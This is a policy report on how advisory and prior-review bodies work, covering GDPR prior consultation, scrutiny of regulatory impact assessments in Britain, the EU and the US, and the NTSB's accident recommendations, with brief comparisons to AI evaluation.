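A company comes under Article 36 only if it states in writing that its own project will still be dangerous after it has done what it can to reduce the risk. Few companies will want to do this. The supermarket chain's assessment probably scores each risk by likelihood and severity. If the result is "high", the chain can add another safeguard or change its rating of a wrongful match from "likely" to "possible". Either change takes an afternoon and removes the duty to consult, while consulting could take 14 weeks or more and would give a regulator written evidence against the project.

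Lawyers have a further reason to avoid classifying a project as high-risk after safeguards. The GDPR separately requires organisations to protect data by design and keep it secure. A project that still poses a high risk after every reasonable safeguard may well break one of those rules, in which case the sensible advice is to drop or change it. There must be few projects left for Article 36, since they would have to be very risky, impossible to make safer, probably still lawful, and worth the wait for consultation.

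The low numbers could mean that the law works. Companies may be fixing or abandoning their riskiest ideas before they need to consult, much as US agencies moved roads to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. The numbers could equally mean that companies underestimate their risks, as US agencies sometimes did with risks to endangered species. A company launching a product also has more money at stake than an agency building a road.

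The American system at least lets outsiders check, because an agency normally has to publish a finding of no significant impact and opponents can sue over it. A company's decision not to consult stays in its own files unless a complaint or a news story leads the authority to ask for them. Authorities have little time to look for such decisions themselves, because they must by law handle every complaint they receive, and in 2024 only five of the EU's authorities thought they had enough staff.

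The "high risk" trigger is also vague. Businesses have complained that they do not know what it covers, and national authorities publish differing lists of the projects that need an assessment. A company that wants to avoid the "high risk" label can usually make a defensible case that its project does not qualify.

### The permits that Europe abandoned

European authorities used to see many more projects in advance. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 required each member state to decide which kinds of processing posed specific risks, and to have its authority examine such processing before it started. Some states hardly applied this rule. The UK's 1998 act allowed a minister to specify which processing needed a preliminary assessment by the regulator, but no minister ever did.

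France went much further. From 2004, an organisation needed the CNIL's authorisation before it could use biometrics to identify people, combine certain databases, or run a file that could exclude people from a benefit or a contract. The CNIL had two months to decide and could extend this to four. If it had not answered by then, the law treated the application as refused. To cope with the volume, the CNIL issued standard authorisations for common uses such as fingerprint locks, and an organisation covered by one only had to declare that it met the terms.

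The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, ran a milder system under a 2001 regulation. Institutions had to notify it before processing health data, evaluating staff or doing other listed things. It had two months to give an opinion, extendable to four, and the law treated silence as a favourable opinion. It published these opinions and could use binding powers if an institution ignored one. At its busiest, the Supervisor issued around a hundred opinions a year for a few dozen institutions. The ICO, which supervises a whole economy, received 30 assessments in five years. The EU institutions filed more because a list specified when they had to, not because they were riskier than British business (many of the opinions concerned sick leave and staff appraisals).

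The EU ended both systems in 2018. According to the GDPR's preamble, the general duty to notify authorities of data processing cost time and money and did not always improve protection. Companies that worked in several countries also had to file different forms in each. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it estimated that ending notification would save businesses about €130 million a year.

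These are good reasons to stop registering every customer database, but weaker reasons to stop examining the few risky ones, which the 1995 Directive treated separately. The Commission seems to have seen the difference, because its 2012 draft would have let authorities list the kinds of processing that required consultation, whatever the company's assessment concluded. If an authority then found that a project broke the rules, the draft said that the authority "shall prohibit" it. The final text of 2016 replaced this duty with a duty to give written advice, and the authorities' list now triggers only an assessment, not consultation.

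Legislators wanted companies to take responsibility for their own compliance, and authorities to spend their time investigating breaches rather than processing forms. A permit can also become outdated, since a company may change its software many times after approval. As an exception, member states may still require prior authorisation for work in the public interest, including public health, and some French research with health data still needs the CNIL's permission.

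### Product launches that changed without Article 36

Regulators have nevertheless held back several well-known products. Most of these cases involve the Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Facebook, Google and other companies with their European headquarters in Ireland.

Facebook planned to launch its dating service in Europe on 13 February 2020. It first told the Irish regulator on 3 February and provided no impact assessment. The regulator said it was very concerned, and on 10 February its officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and collected documents. Facebook postponed the launch. The company said it had finished its assessment in good time, had no legal duty to announce new products to the regulator, and had done so as a courtesy. Facebook was right about the law if its assessment had found no remaining high risk. The service opened in October 2020, after changes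 that mainly concerned what it told users about their data.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. The Irish regulator said Google had told it of the launch only recently, and that it had seen neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment. Google launched Bard a month later, with more information for users and more control over their data, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. Neither side's public statements suggest that a formal prior consultation took place. In September 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before it trained PaLM 2, one of its language models.

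Meta announced in May 2024 that it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from 26 June. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries. On 14 June, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused the plan. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, for a common opinion on AI models, and the Board issued it in December. Meta started training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. By then it had given users a longer notice period and a simpler objection form, and had added filters to remove some personal data. In its account, the regulator described these changes as responses to its recommendations and again did not mention Article 36.

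In April 2023, Snap released its My AI chatbot to all Snapchat users in the UK, many of them teenagers, without prior consultation. That October, the ICO said in a preliminary enforcement notice that Snap might not have assessed the risks properly, as Article 35 requires, and might have to stop offering the chatbot in the UK. Snap rewrote its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case. My AI stayed available throughout.

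In the three Irish cases, contact with a regulator delayed a product, and the company changed it before launch. None of the three companies appears to have triggered the Regulation's prior consultation procedure. They spoke to the regulator late and informally, and then waited although no deadline or order forced them to, most likely because of the regulator's powers under Article 58. X did not wait. It had already begun training its Grok model on Europeans' posts when the Irish regulator went to the High Court in August 2024 for an order to stop it. X agreed within days to suspend the use of the data.

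Besides pressure from regulators, Meta faced eleven complaints, and newspapers covered every one of these delays. The evidence about what changed comes mostly from the regulators and the companies, who both have reason to describe their talks as productive. The changes they list are largely better notices and easier ways to object, and the companies kept their basic products. Still, data protection authorities obtained these delays when no European AI regulator could have, before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

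### Reform in Britain and the EU

After a consultation that closed in November 2021, the UK government decided to stop requiring companies to consult the regulator, hoping they would talk more freely if they faced no penalty for staying away. Its bill would have changed "must consult" to "may consult", but it died when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the bill, keeps the duty to consult. It also creates an Information Commission to take over from the ICO, as SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* notes. The regulator receives about half a dozen submissions a year, so the change to "may consult" would have made little practical difference.

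In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules for the impact assessment that comes before consultation. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the national lists of projects that need an assessment with one European list, and add a second list of projects that do not need one. It would also introduce a common template and method for assessments. The European Data Protection Board would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission would adopt them.

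Member states objected to the Commission's role. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Germany argued that the Board should set the lists itself and that involving the Commission too would cause delays. It also proposed that authorities run "regulatory sandboxes", where companies could test a technique under supervision before using it. A compromise draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would make the Board responsible for the lists, which it would have to publish within nine months and review at least every three years.

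A common list would make it harder for a company to claim that its project needed no assessment. But neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft amends Article 36, so the company would still decide whether a high risk remained after the assessment. The data protection authorities did defend prior control in one part of the package. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted businesses that broker data between other parties to keep registering before they start, at least where the personal data is high-risk.

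Member states settled their joint position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

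## Review of regulatory impact analysis

A regulatory impact analysis estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and compares them with the alternatives, including doing nothing. The department that wants the rule usually writes the analysis, so it has a reason to choose assumptions that favour its plan. Britain, the European Union and the United States each have a body that checks these analyses.

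Suppose a health ministry wants to require sprinklers in 1,000 older care homes, at £100,000 each, or £100 million in all. If sprinklers would save five lives a year for 20 years, and the government values each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £200 million and the rule looks worthwhile. (A real analysis would count future benefits for less.) At two lives a year, the benefit falls to £80 million, which is less than the sprinklers cost. The ministry's estimate of lives saved may rest on a handful of past fires. A reviewer asks where the estimate came from and whether the ministry considered something cheaper, such as better alarms.

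The British reviewer of impact assessments can only publish its opinion, and almost nothing enforces a bad rating. The EU reviewer can require a department to revise its assessment, and if the revision also fails, only a senior politician can let the proposal proceed. The US reviewer can return a rule to the agency that wrote it. Lawsuits gave US environmental impact statements much of their force, and data protection authorities can ban a project.

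### Red ratings in Britain

The Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts that the government set up in 2009, rates assessments green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose). It stresses that it judges the evidence for a policy, not the policy itself (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). Departments must generally submit an assessment if they expect a measure to cost or save businesses more than £10 million a year. Since departments make that estimate themselves, they have some say in whether the Committee sees the measure.

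The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since the rules changed in 2023. When an assessment falls short, the Committee usually warns the department privately and lets it try again. Of the 122 assessments, 70% were rated green when first submitted and 95% were rated green by the end, while six ended with a red rating.

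Ministers can proceed with a bill even if the Committee gives its impact assessment a red rating. In February 2023 the Committee gave that rating to the assessment for a bill on minimum service levels during strikes, because the assessment had not properly examined the effects on small businesses. The House of Commons had already passed the bill, which became law that July. LabourList's *Watchdog says government assessment of anti-strike bill not fit for purpose* (2023) quotes Angela Rayner, then deputy leader of the opposition, calling the rating a "damning judgement".

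By autumn 2024 Rayner was deputy prime minister and was taking the Employment Rights Bill through Parliament. The bill would repeal the strikes law, among many other things. The government submitted the bill's impact assessment eight days after introducing it. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the assessment red in *Employment Rights Bill* (2024) because eight of its 23 component assessments were unfit. One of the eight concerned the repeal of the strikes law, according to Michelmores' *Regulatory Policy Committee states impact assessments for the Employment Rights Bill*. Parliament therefore both made and repealed the strikes law after the Committee had found the evidence for doing so inadequate.

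Ministers dropped another proposal whose assessment was rated unfit, a right to claim unfair dismissal from the first day in a job, before the Employment Rights Bill passed in December 2025. They replaced it with a six-month qualifying period after long opposition from employers and the House of Lords. Those opponents could quote the red rating, but they had many other arguments.

The Regulatory Policy Committee gave another red rating in August 2026, to the Home Office's assessment for the Immigration and Asylum Bill. *RPC opinion* (2026) states that the rating is advisory and does not prevent a department from going ahead. UK AISI is in much the same position with AI developers, except that the Committee publishes a clear pass or fail.

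### Second opinions in Brussels

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board sits inside the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. In 2023 it had nine seats, four for people recruited from outside and five for Commission officials. The Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes how the Board reviews impact assessments. A department submits a draft about four weeks before a Board meeting. The members send back a checklist of weaknesses, the department may reply in writing, and the two sides then discuss the draft for about an hour.

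The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. If the Board has reservations, the department must amend the assessment before the proposal can proceed. If the opinion is negative, the department must substantially revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, one of the Commission's vice-presidents decides whether the proposal may go ahead, and in what form. The Board publishes its opinions only after the Commission has adopted the proposal, so unless a negative opinion leaks, critics cannot use it to put pressure on the Commission before then.

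From 2016 to 2023 the Board examined 434 impact assessments and gave 165 of them (38%) a negative first opinion. Only nine (about 2%) received a second negative opinion, though departments had not yet resubmitted all the assessments that failed in 2023 when the Board compiled the figures.

One of the nine concerned a law that would make large companies look for and deal with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The Board rejected the assessment in May 2021 and again that November. In its second opinion, *Impact assessment / Sustainable Corporate Governance*, the Board acknowledged the department's revisions. But it still thought the department had not shown how serious the problem was, or why company directors needed new legal duties on top of the supply chain checks.

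By then the Commission had delayed the proposal three times. Four members of the European Parliament obtained some of the Board's correspondence and complained of persistent lobbying by opponents of the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MEPs receive partial disclosure from EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2022).

The responsible vice-president let the proposal proceed, and the Commission published it in February 2022. The Commission had by then excluded small and medium-sized companies and reduced the directors' duties, which addressed part of the Board's criticism. EU legislators adopted the law in 2024 for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

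The EU then narrowed the law before any company had to comply with it. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken it through Omnibus I, a package amending several laws at once. The European Parliament (2025) adopted its position on the package that December, and Hinks (2026), in *EU Council passes the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, reported the member states' approval two months later. The law now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. The Board's two negative opinions had helped delay and narrow the original proposal but had not stopped it. The Board could not give an opinion on the later cuts because the Commission proposed them without an impact assessment.

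### Returns from the White House

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules from federal agencies, normally both as proposals and in final form. A 1993 executive order gives it 90 days, with extensions, and bars an agency from publishing the rule during the review. The agency can publish if the time expires, which is formally a kind of deemed clearance, but agency heads can ask for more time and tend to do so when OIRA wants it.

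OIRA can clear a rule with or without changes, return it, or encourage the agency to withdraw it. Its grounds for returning a rule include inadequate analysis and a poor fit with the President's policies and priorities. The British and European reviewers are not allowed to consider whether a policy is politically welcome. OIRA's political role makes it more powerful but also makes it hard to interpret a return as a judgement on evidence.

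The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* reports that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) usually reviews 500 to 700 rules a year. According to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, OIRA completed 554 reviews in 2024, clearing 486 rules with changes and only 24 without. It sends rules back to agencies much less often. In the early 2000s John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, returned more than twenty rules in about eighteen months. That was more than OIRA returned in the eight Clinton years, but still only around 2% of reviews.

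In the best-known return, in September 2011, OIRA sent back an Environmental Protection Agency rule that would have tightened the limit on ozone in the air from 75 parts per billion to 70. OIRA acted on President Obama's instructions and argued that the agency would soon have to review the limit anyway, with newer science. The agency adopted the 70 limit in 2015. Mainly because of the President's view of the timing, OIRA had delayed the rule by four years, which neither of the European reviewers could have done alone.

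The changes OIRA makes to the rules it clears probably matter more, but they are harder to assess. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2003 study of 85 rules by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The study found that OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of them. But OIRA most often changed the wording of the explanation that introduces a rule, which does not alter what anyone must do.

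### Better documents and changed decisions

Review can improve an analysis without changing the rule. In Britain, 30% of assessments fell short at first, and 5% were still rated red at the end. In the EU, the share of negative opinions fell from 38% to about 2%. The two review bodies use different standards, so the sizes of these falls are not comparable. But departments evidently fix most of the assessments that fall short, even when the reviewer cannot block anything.

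Departments do not seem to have learned much from the EU Board's reviews, since the Board rejected 42% of first drafts in both 2016 and 2023. However, its standards may have risen in between, because the Commission added new things for it to check.

American researchers have scored analyses independently of the reviewer. *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Hahn et al., 2000) used a checklist of the executive order's requirements to score the analyses for 48 major US rules from 1996 to 1999. Agencies had calculated net benefits (benefits minus costs) for only 29% of the rules and had not discussed any alternatives for 27%. Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007) applied a similar checklist to 74 Environmental Protection Agency analyses from 1982 to 1999 and found no clear improvement over time, although OIRA had reviewed the agency's rules throughout that period. Checklists of this kind show whether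 an analysis includes a figure but don't test the figure's accuracy.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used a more demanding scorecard. Its reviewers rated each analysis from zero to five on twelve questions, including whether the agency appeared to have used the analysis in its decision. *Continuity, Change, and Priorities*, by Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall (2013), compared major rules proposed from 2008 to 2010 and found that the quality of analysis was generally low.

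They also found that agencies close to an administration's priorities tended to write weaker analyses. More liberal agencies wrote better ones under Bush, and more conservative agencies did under Obama. This is probably because an agency whose rule the White House wants can get it through with a poor analysis. If so, OIRA was least strict with the President's highest priorities. But a scorer sees only what an agency wrote about its use of the analysis, and officials may have used it without saying so, or claimed to have used it when they had not.

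Case studies are more encouraging. In *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), Richard Morgenstern collected twelve accounts of environmental rules, mostly by people who had worked on them, and concluded that economic analysis had improved every rule. In the clearest case, the EPA's economists found in the 1980s that the health benefits of removing lead from petrol far exceeded the cost to refiners, and the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90%. But these were selected cases, and the contributors had reason to think their own work useful. Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008) surveyed the wider evidence and found little sign that economic analysis had greatly improved regulatory decisions.

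In 2010 the European Court of Auditors studied whether impact assessments influenced EU policymaking. Its auditors examined a sample of assessments and questioned the officials who wrote, reviewed and used them. They concluded that the assessments had helped the Commission design better proposals, but that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rarely assessed their own amendments. This is better evidence of use than a scorecard provides, although it depends partly on officials' accounts of their own behaviour. The auditors reviewed the system again in 2020 and found that one remaining problem was that some important proposals had no assessment.

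More recent figures suggest that legislators often do not look closely at impact assessments. According to the Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026), its working groups substantively discussed only 23 of the 38 assessments they received in 2025. The Council has never carried out an impact assessment of its own amendments.

The *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025* of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, compares whole systems using scores based on government officials' answers about which procedures their country requires and follows. OECD staff check the answers. It found that 82% of members systematically require public consultation on new rules, but only 33% give direct feedback to those who respond. A country can score well even if its procedures never change a decision. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced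 EU Rulebook* (2026) cites the OECD in calling the Commission's system one of the most advanced. The answers behind that ranking predate 2025, when the Commission bypassed the system for many of its main proposals.

### Proposals too urgent to assess

The European Commission's rules let it skip an impact assessment when a proposal is urgent, and until 2026 they did not define urgency. The Council counted 116 proposals under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in 2025, of which 38, or 33%, came with an assessment. That share has averaged 47% since 2014 and peaked at 67% in 2017. Some of the 78 proposals without an assessment were too minor or technical to need one. But none of the first ten omnibus packages had one, and the first six, which were studied by RegWatchEurope, a network of national scrutiny bodies, changed more than 50 EU laws.

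For 43 of the proposals without an assessment, the Commission published a staff document with the available evidence, up to three months after the proposal. The Board's usual review of impact assessments did not cover these documents.

Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, about the Commission's handling of Omnibus I, two proposals against migrant smuggling, and changes to farm subsidies. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) sets out the reasons. The Commission had justified urgency by its own political priorities in one case, geopolitical changes in another, and farmers' protests in the third. The Ombudsman thought this reading of urgency would let the Commission's leaders call anything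 urgent. Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I. The Commission published its evidence for the farming changes only after they had become law.

The Ombudsman asked the Commission to define urgency, to record who requested each exemption and why, and to find a way to gather evidence and views even when acting quickly. In February 2026 the Commission replied that it had good reasons to act quickly in all three cases. It promised to record and explain future exemptions and to consider clearer criteria. The Ombudsman's finding was only advisory, and the Commission did not withdraw the proposals. Member states approved Omnibus I the same month.

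The Commission's criteria, published in April, cover crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last is close to the justification the Ombudsman had criticised. When she closed the cases in June, she called this criterion too vague and said the Commission had not removed the risk that urgent law-making would become normal. She also noticed that the promised record-keeping seemed to cover only requests from departments, whereas in her three cases the request had come from the top of the Commission.

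The April reforms should bring more proposals before the Board, because they allow shorter assessments. But only major proposals will get a positive or negative opinion. For "targeted" changes to existing laws, and for urgent proposals with an assessment, the Board will make recommendations without a rating. Its opinion on a package of tax changes, *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation*, already takes this form. The Board asked for "substantial improvements", but its overall verdict was "Not qualified", so there was no negative opinion for a vice-president to override.

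Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the larger gap lies earlier, when the Commission classifies its own proposal as major, targeted or urgent. The Board cannot review that choice. Companies can similarly avoid data protection consultation by rating their own remaining risk as low. The courts offer little help, since the EU's General Court repeated in November 2025 that legislators do not always need an impact assessment and are not bound by one.

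Britain has had the same problem on a smaller scale. The Regulatory Policy Committee complains in *Too many Impact Assessments are submitted late* (2025) that bills sometimes reach Parliament before it has received the assessment. In April 2025, Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day to keep British Steel's furnaces running. According to the Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025), it sent its opinion on the assessment to the department that December and published it in January 2026. Delaying the law for a cost estimate would have been unreasonable, but the opinion came too late to influence the vote.

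### The American and British reviewers since 2025

President Trump has given OIRA more agencies to review and less time for some of the work. A February 2025 order extended its review to independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which earlier presidents had left out. Another order required agencies to remove at least ten rules for every new one. In October 2025, OIRA said it would normally review rules that reduce regulation within 28 days, and repeals of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful within 14.

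In a January 2026 rule on pollution from gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty, but still estimated the costs to industry. A reviewer outside the executive branch might have objected to valuing the costs but not these benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs answers to the same President as the agency, and the rule went ahead.

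The British government considered abolishing its Regulatory Policy Committee. In March 2026 a finance ministry official told a parliamentary committee that ministers were reviewing whether the body had slowed reforms (Figueiredo, 2026). Eight business groups had objected to the idea, according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*, and in April the Royal Statistical Society (2026) joined a letter urging the Prime Minister to consult Parliament and the public first. Businesses value the Committee because it checks what new rules will cost them. An AI evaluator could not count on the same support from the companies it tests, because its findings tend to create costs for them.

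In late November 2026, Gibson, who chairs the Committee, counted 40 overdue reviews of existing regulations, down from 47 in May (Gibson, *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, 2026). Departments are legally required to carry out these reviews, but Gibson can do little more than publish the list. The same week, ministers appointed a chair for a revived Better Regulation Executive, a central government unit that will oversee a plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter (Business Quarter, *Government revives business regulation reform executive*, 2026).

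## Accident recommendations that must be answered: the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It recommends changes to whoever could prevent another accident, such as a regulator, an airline or a state government. Like the British Regulatory Policy Committee, it cannot make anybody follow its advice. Yet recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That record is the best argument for making a safety reviewer's findings advisory rather than binding.

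### How a recommendation gets an answer

Congress moved the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in 1974 because the Department's agencies regulate transport and may share the blame for an accident. After a maintenance machine killed a track worker in Massachusetts, for example, the NTSB criticised the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railways, as well as the companies working on the line.

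Investigators usually set out within hours of a major accident. People from the companies and regulators involved help them gather the facts, which makes the facts hard to dispute later. Some investigations include public hearings. The board's five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the final report and its recommendations.

Each recommendation names a recipient and an action. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging pipeline companies to adopt formal safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025.

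Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the Department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for any part it will adopt and reasons for any part it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the answer. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the Department has refused or not finished, and explain any missed deadlines.

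The Secretary of Transportation must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but may refuse to adopt them. This duty does not apply to companies, states or trade associations. The NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days too, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but it cannot require a reply.

The NTSB then gives each recommendation a public status. If a recipient disagrees and the NTSB is not persuaded, the status becomes "Open—Unacceptable Response", and it can stay that way for years. *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the NTSB expects most recipients to finish within three to five years but allows six to ten for changes that need a regulation or a state law.

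From 1990 to 2023 the NTSB also published a Most Wanted List of the improvements it was campaigning for. GAO interviewed ten recipients of recommendations, and none said the list had influenced their actions. It was more useful to outsiders. One campaign group told a state legislature that the NTSB had listed ignition locks, which stop a drunk driver from starting a car, as a priority. All five Transportation Department agencies that GAO interviewed said a recommendation could strengthen the case for a new rule if the data already supported one.

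Fear of lawsuits gave environmental impact statements much of their force, but it probably matters less for NTSB recommendations, because US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. Recipients more likely comply because they do not want another crash, especially after rejecting in writing a recommendation that could have prevented it.

### What counts as acceptance

According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recipient can satisfy a recommendation with an alternative that meets the same objective. If the recipient convinces the NTSB that the recommendation would not work or would cause other problems, the NTSB closes it as "reconsidered", which is neither a success nor a failure.

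These categories affect the reported acceptance rate. In a table from early 2009, the NTSB gave the Transportation Department's agencies a combined rate of 82%. That figure counted satisfactory promises as acceptance even if the agencies had not yet kept them, and it left out recommendations that the NTSB had reconsidered, replaced or dropped as no longer applicable. Measured as completed action's share of all closed recommendations, the rate would have been 75%, which is still high for advice that nobody had to follow.

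Rates in the same table also differed between regulators, at 89% for the highway safety agency, 82% for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 76% for the FRA and 73% for the Coast Guard.

The 2025 figures show why a rate based on closed recommendations can mislead:

| Recipient | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open at year end, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
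| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Highway safety agency | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | not reported |

The FRA had a perfect record on the recommendations closed that year, but 38 others were still open with answers the NTSB had judged unacceptable. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the FRA had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. The FAA's record also looks worse over a longer period. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash.

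Recipients other than federal transport regulators accepted 94% of the recommendations closed in 2025, compared with 84% for the regulators. The first group includes states, local governments and trade associations as well as companies, so 94% is not a rate for private firms alone. The gap makes sense because a railway can change its manual in a few weeks, while a regulator usually has to write a rule, estimate its costs and benefits, and get White House clearance if the rule is significant.

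The NTSB does no cost-benefit analysis, because it thinks the recipient is better placed to judge what a reduction in risk is worth. Regulators complained to GAO about this. The NTSB had once recommended putting breathalysers on every train to test the operators. The FRA estimated that they would cost $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain, and it decided not to propose a rule.

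Some recommendations also change behaviour even though they count as failures. In 2011 the NTSB asked the truck and bus regulator to ban commercial drivers from using handheld or hands-free phones. The regulator banned handheld phones for interstate drivers but said it lacked the evidence for a wider ban, and the NTSB recorded the outcome as unacceptable.

The rate also excludes changes that recipients make before the NTSB recommends anything. The agency counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at a Pennsylvania station that May, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to such stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour while the investigation was still open.

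A bigger weakness is that the rate weights every recommendation equally. The pipeline regulator's bulletin, which required nothing of pipeline companies, counts as much as a rule that would force a whole industry to buy new equipment. Recipients may well accept the cheap recommendations and resist the expensive ones. If so, 82% overstates how much of the NTSB's safety programme they have adopted.

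### Train control, 1969 to 2020

American railways took half a century to adopt positive train control, which can stop a train automatically if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut. The collision killed four people and injured 43, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). In October 1970, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) study the feasibility of requiring "a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains meet.

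The FRA commissioned a study and replied that the best system was too expensive and needed too much equipment to be possible at the time. The NTSB closed the recommendation as "acceptable action". In his column *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, the former railway manager Schanoes uses this to mock the NTSB's claim that it had been asking for positive train control ever since Darien. He is right that the first recommendation asked only for a study, but in 1971 the NTSB recommended that the FRA's future requirements include automatic speed control on all passenger trains.

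Train control was on the NTSB's first Most Wanted List in 1990. In February 1996, a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided near Silver Spring, Maryland, killing 11 people on the commuter train. The NTSB recommended that CSX, which owned the track, install positive train control. The FRA still thought the technology too expensive. In 1998, according to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*, the FRA warned that the cost could force passenger services to close and push travellers towards less safe transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits.

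On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB (2015) found that the engineer had been texting and that positive train control would have prevented the collision. The month after the crash, Congress required the system on many main lines. The requirement covered about 60,000 miles of track, at an estimated cost of $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

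Even a binding law did not produce quick results. Congress set a deadline of December 2015, then extended it to 2018, and to 2020 for railways that met certain conditions. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it. The next month, the NTSB (2021) said it would close its last key recommendations about it, including the one to CSX. By its count, the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents since Darien that the system could have prevented.

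Those accidents killed almost 300 people. But Schanoes objects that the count includes accidents from before the 1990s, when the satellite positioning on which many modern systems rely was not readily available to civilians. The FRA's concern about cost was reasonable too. Even if the system had prevented every one of those deaths, $14 billion works out at about $47 million per life, several times what US agencies normally assume a life saved is worth. (This leaves out injuries and damage, which would strengthen the case for the system, and running costs, which would weaken it.)

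The NTSB's advice mattered because it gave Congress a well-developed proposal when the Chatsworth collision prompted it to act. But 38 years of recommendations had not persuaded the FRA to require positive train control, and the railways installed it nationwide only after Congress ordered them to.

### The same advice before and after a crash

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying Route 4, which passed close to the approach to one of the airport's runways.

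After an earlier near miss, a working group on helicopter traffic at the airport had recommended moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In March 2025 the NTSB made an urgent recommendation to close the part of the route nearest the airport when certain runways were in use. The Transportation Secretary acted immediately, and the FAA closed that part of the route. In January 2026 the FAA added an interim rule restricting flights near the airport.

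The deaths must explain much of the difference in response, but not all of it, because the working group also lacked the NTSB's standing and had no right to a published answer.

Progress on the rest of the NTSB's advice has been slower. Its final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations to various bodies, and the FAA sent its first formal response in May. The law sets no penalty for a vague answer, and The Air Current reports that on several points the FAA did not say whether it would do what the NTSB had asked and gave no timelines.

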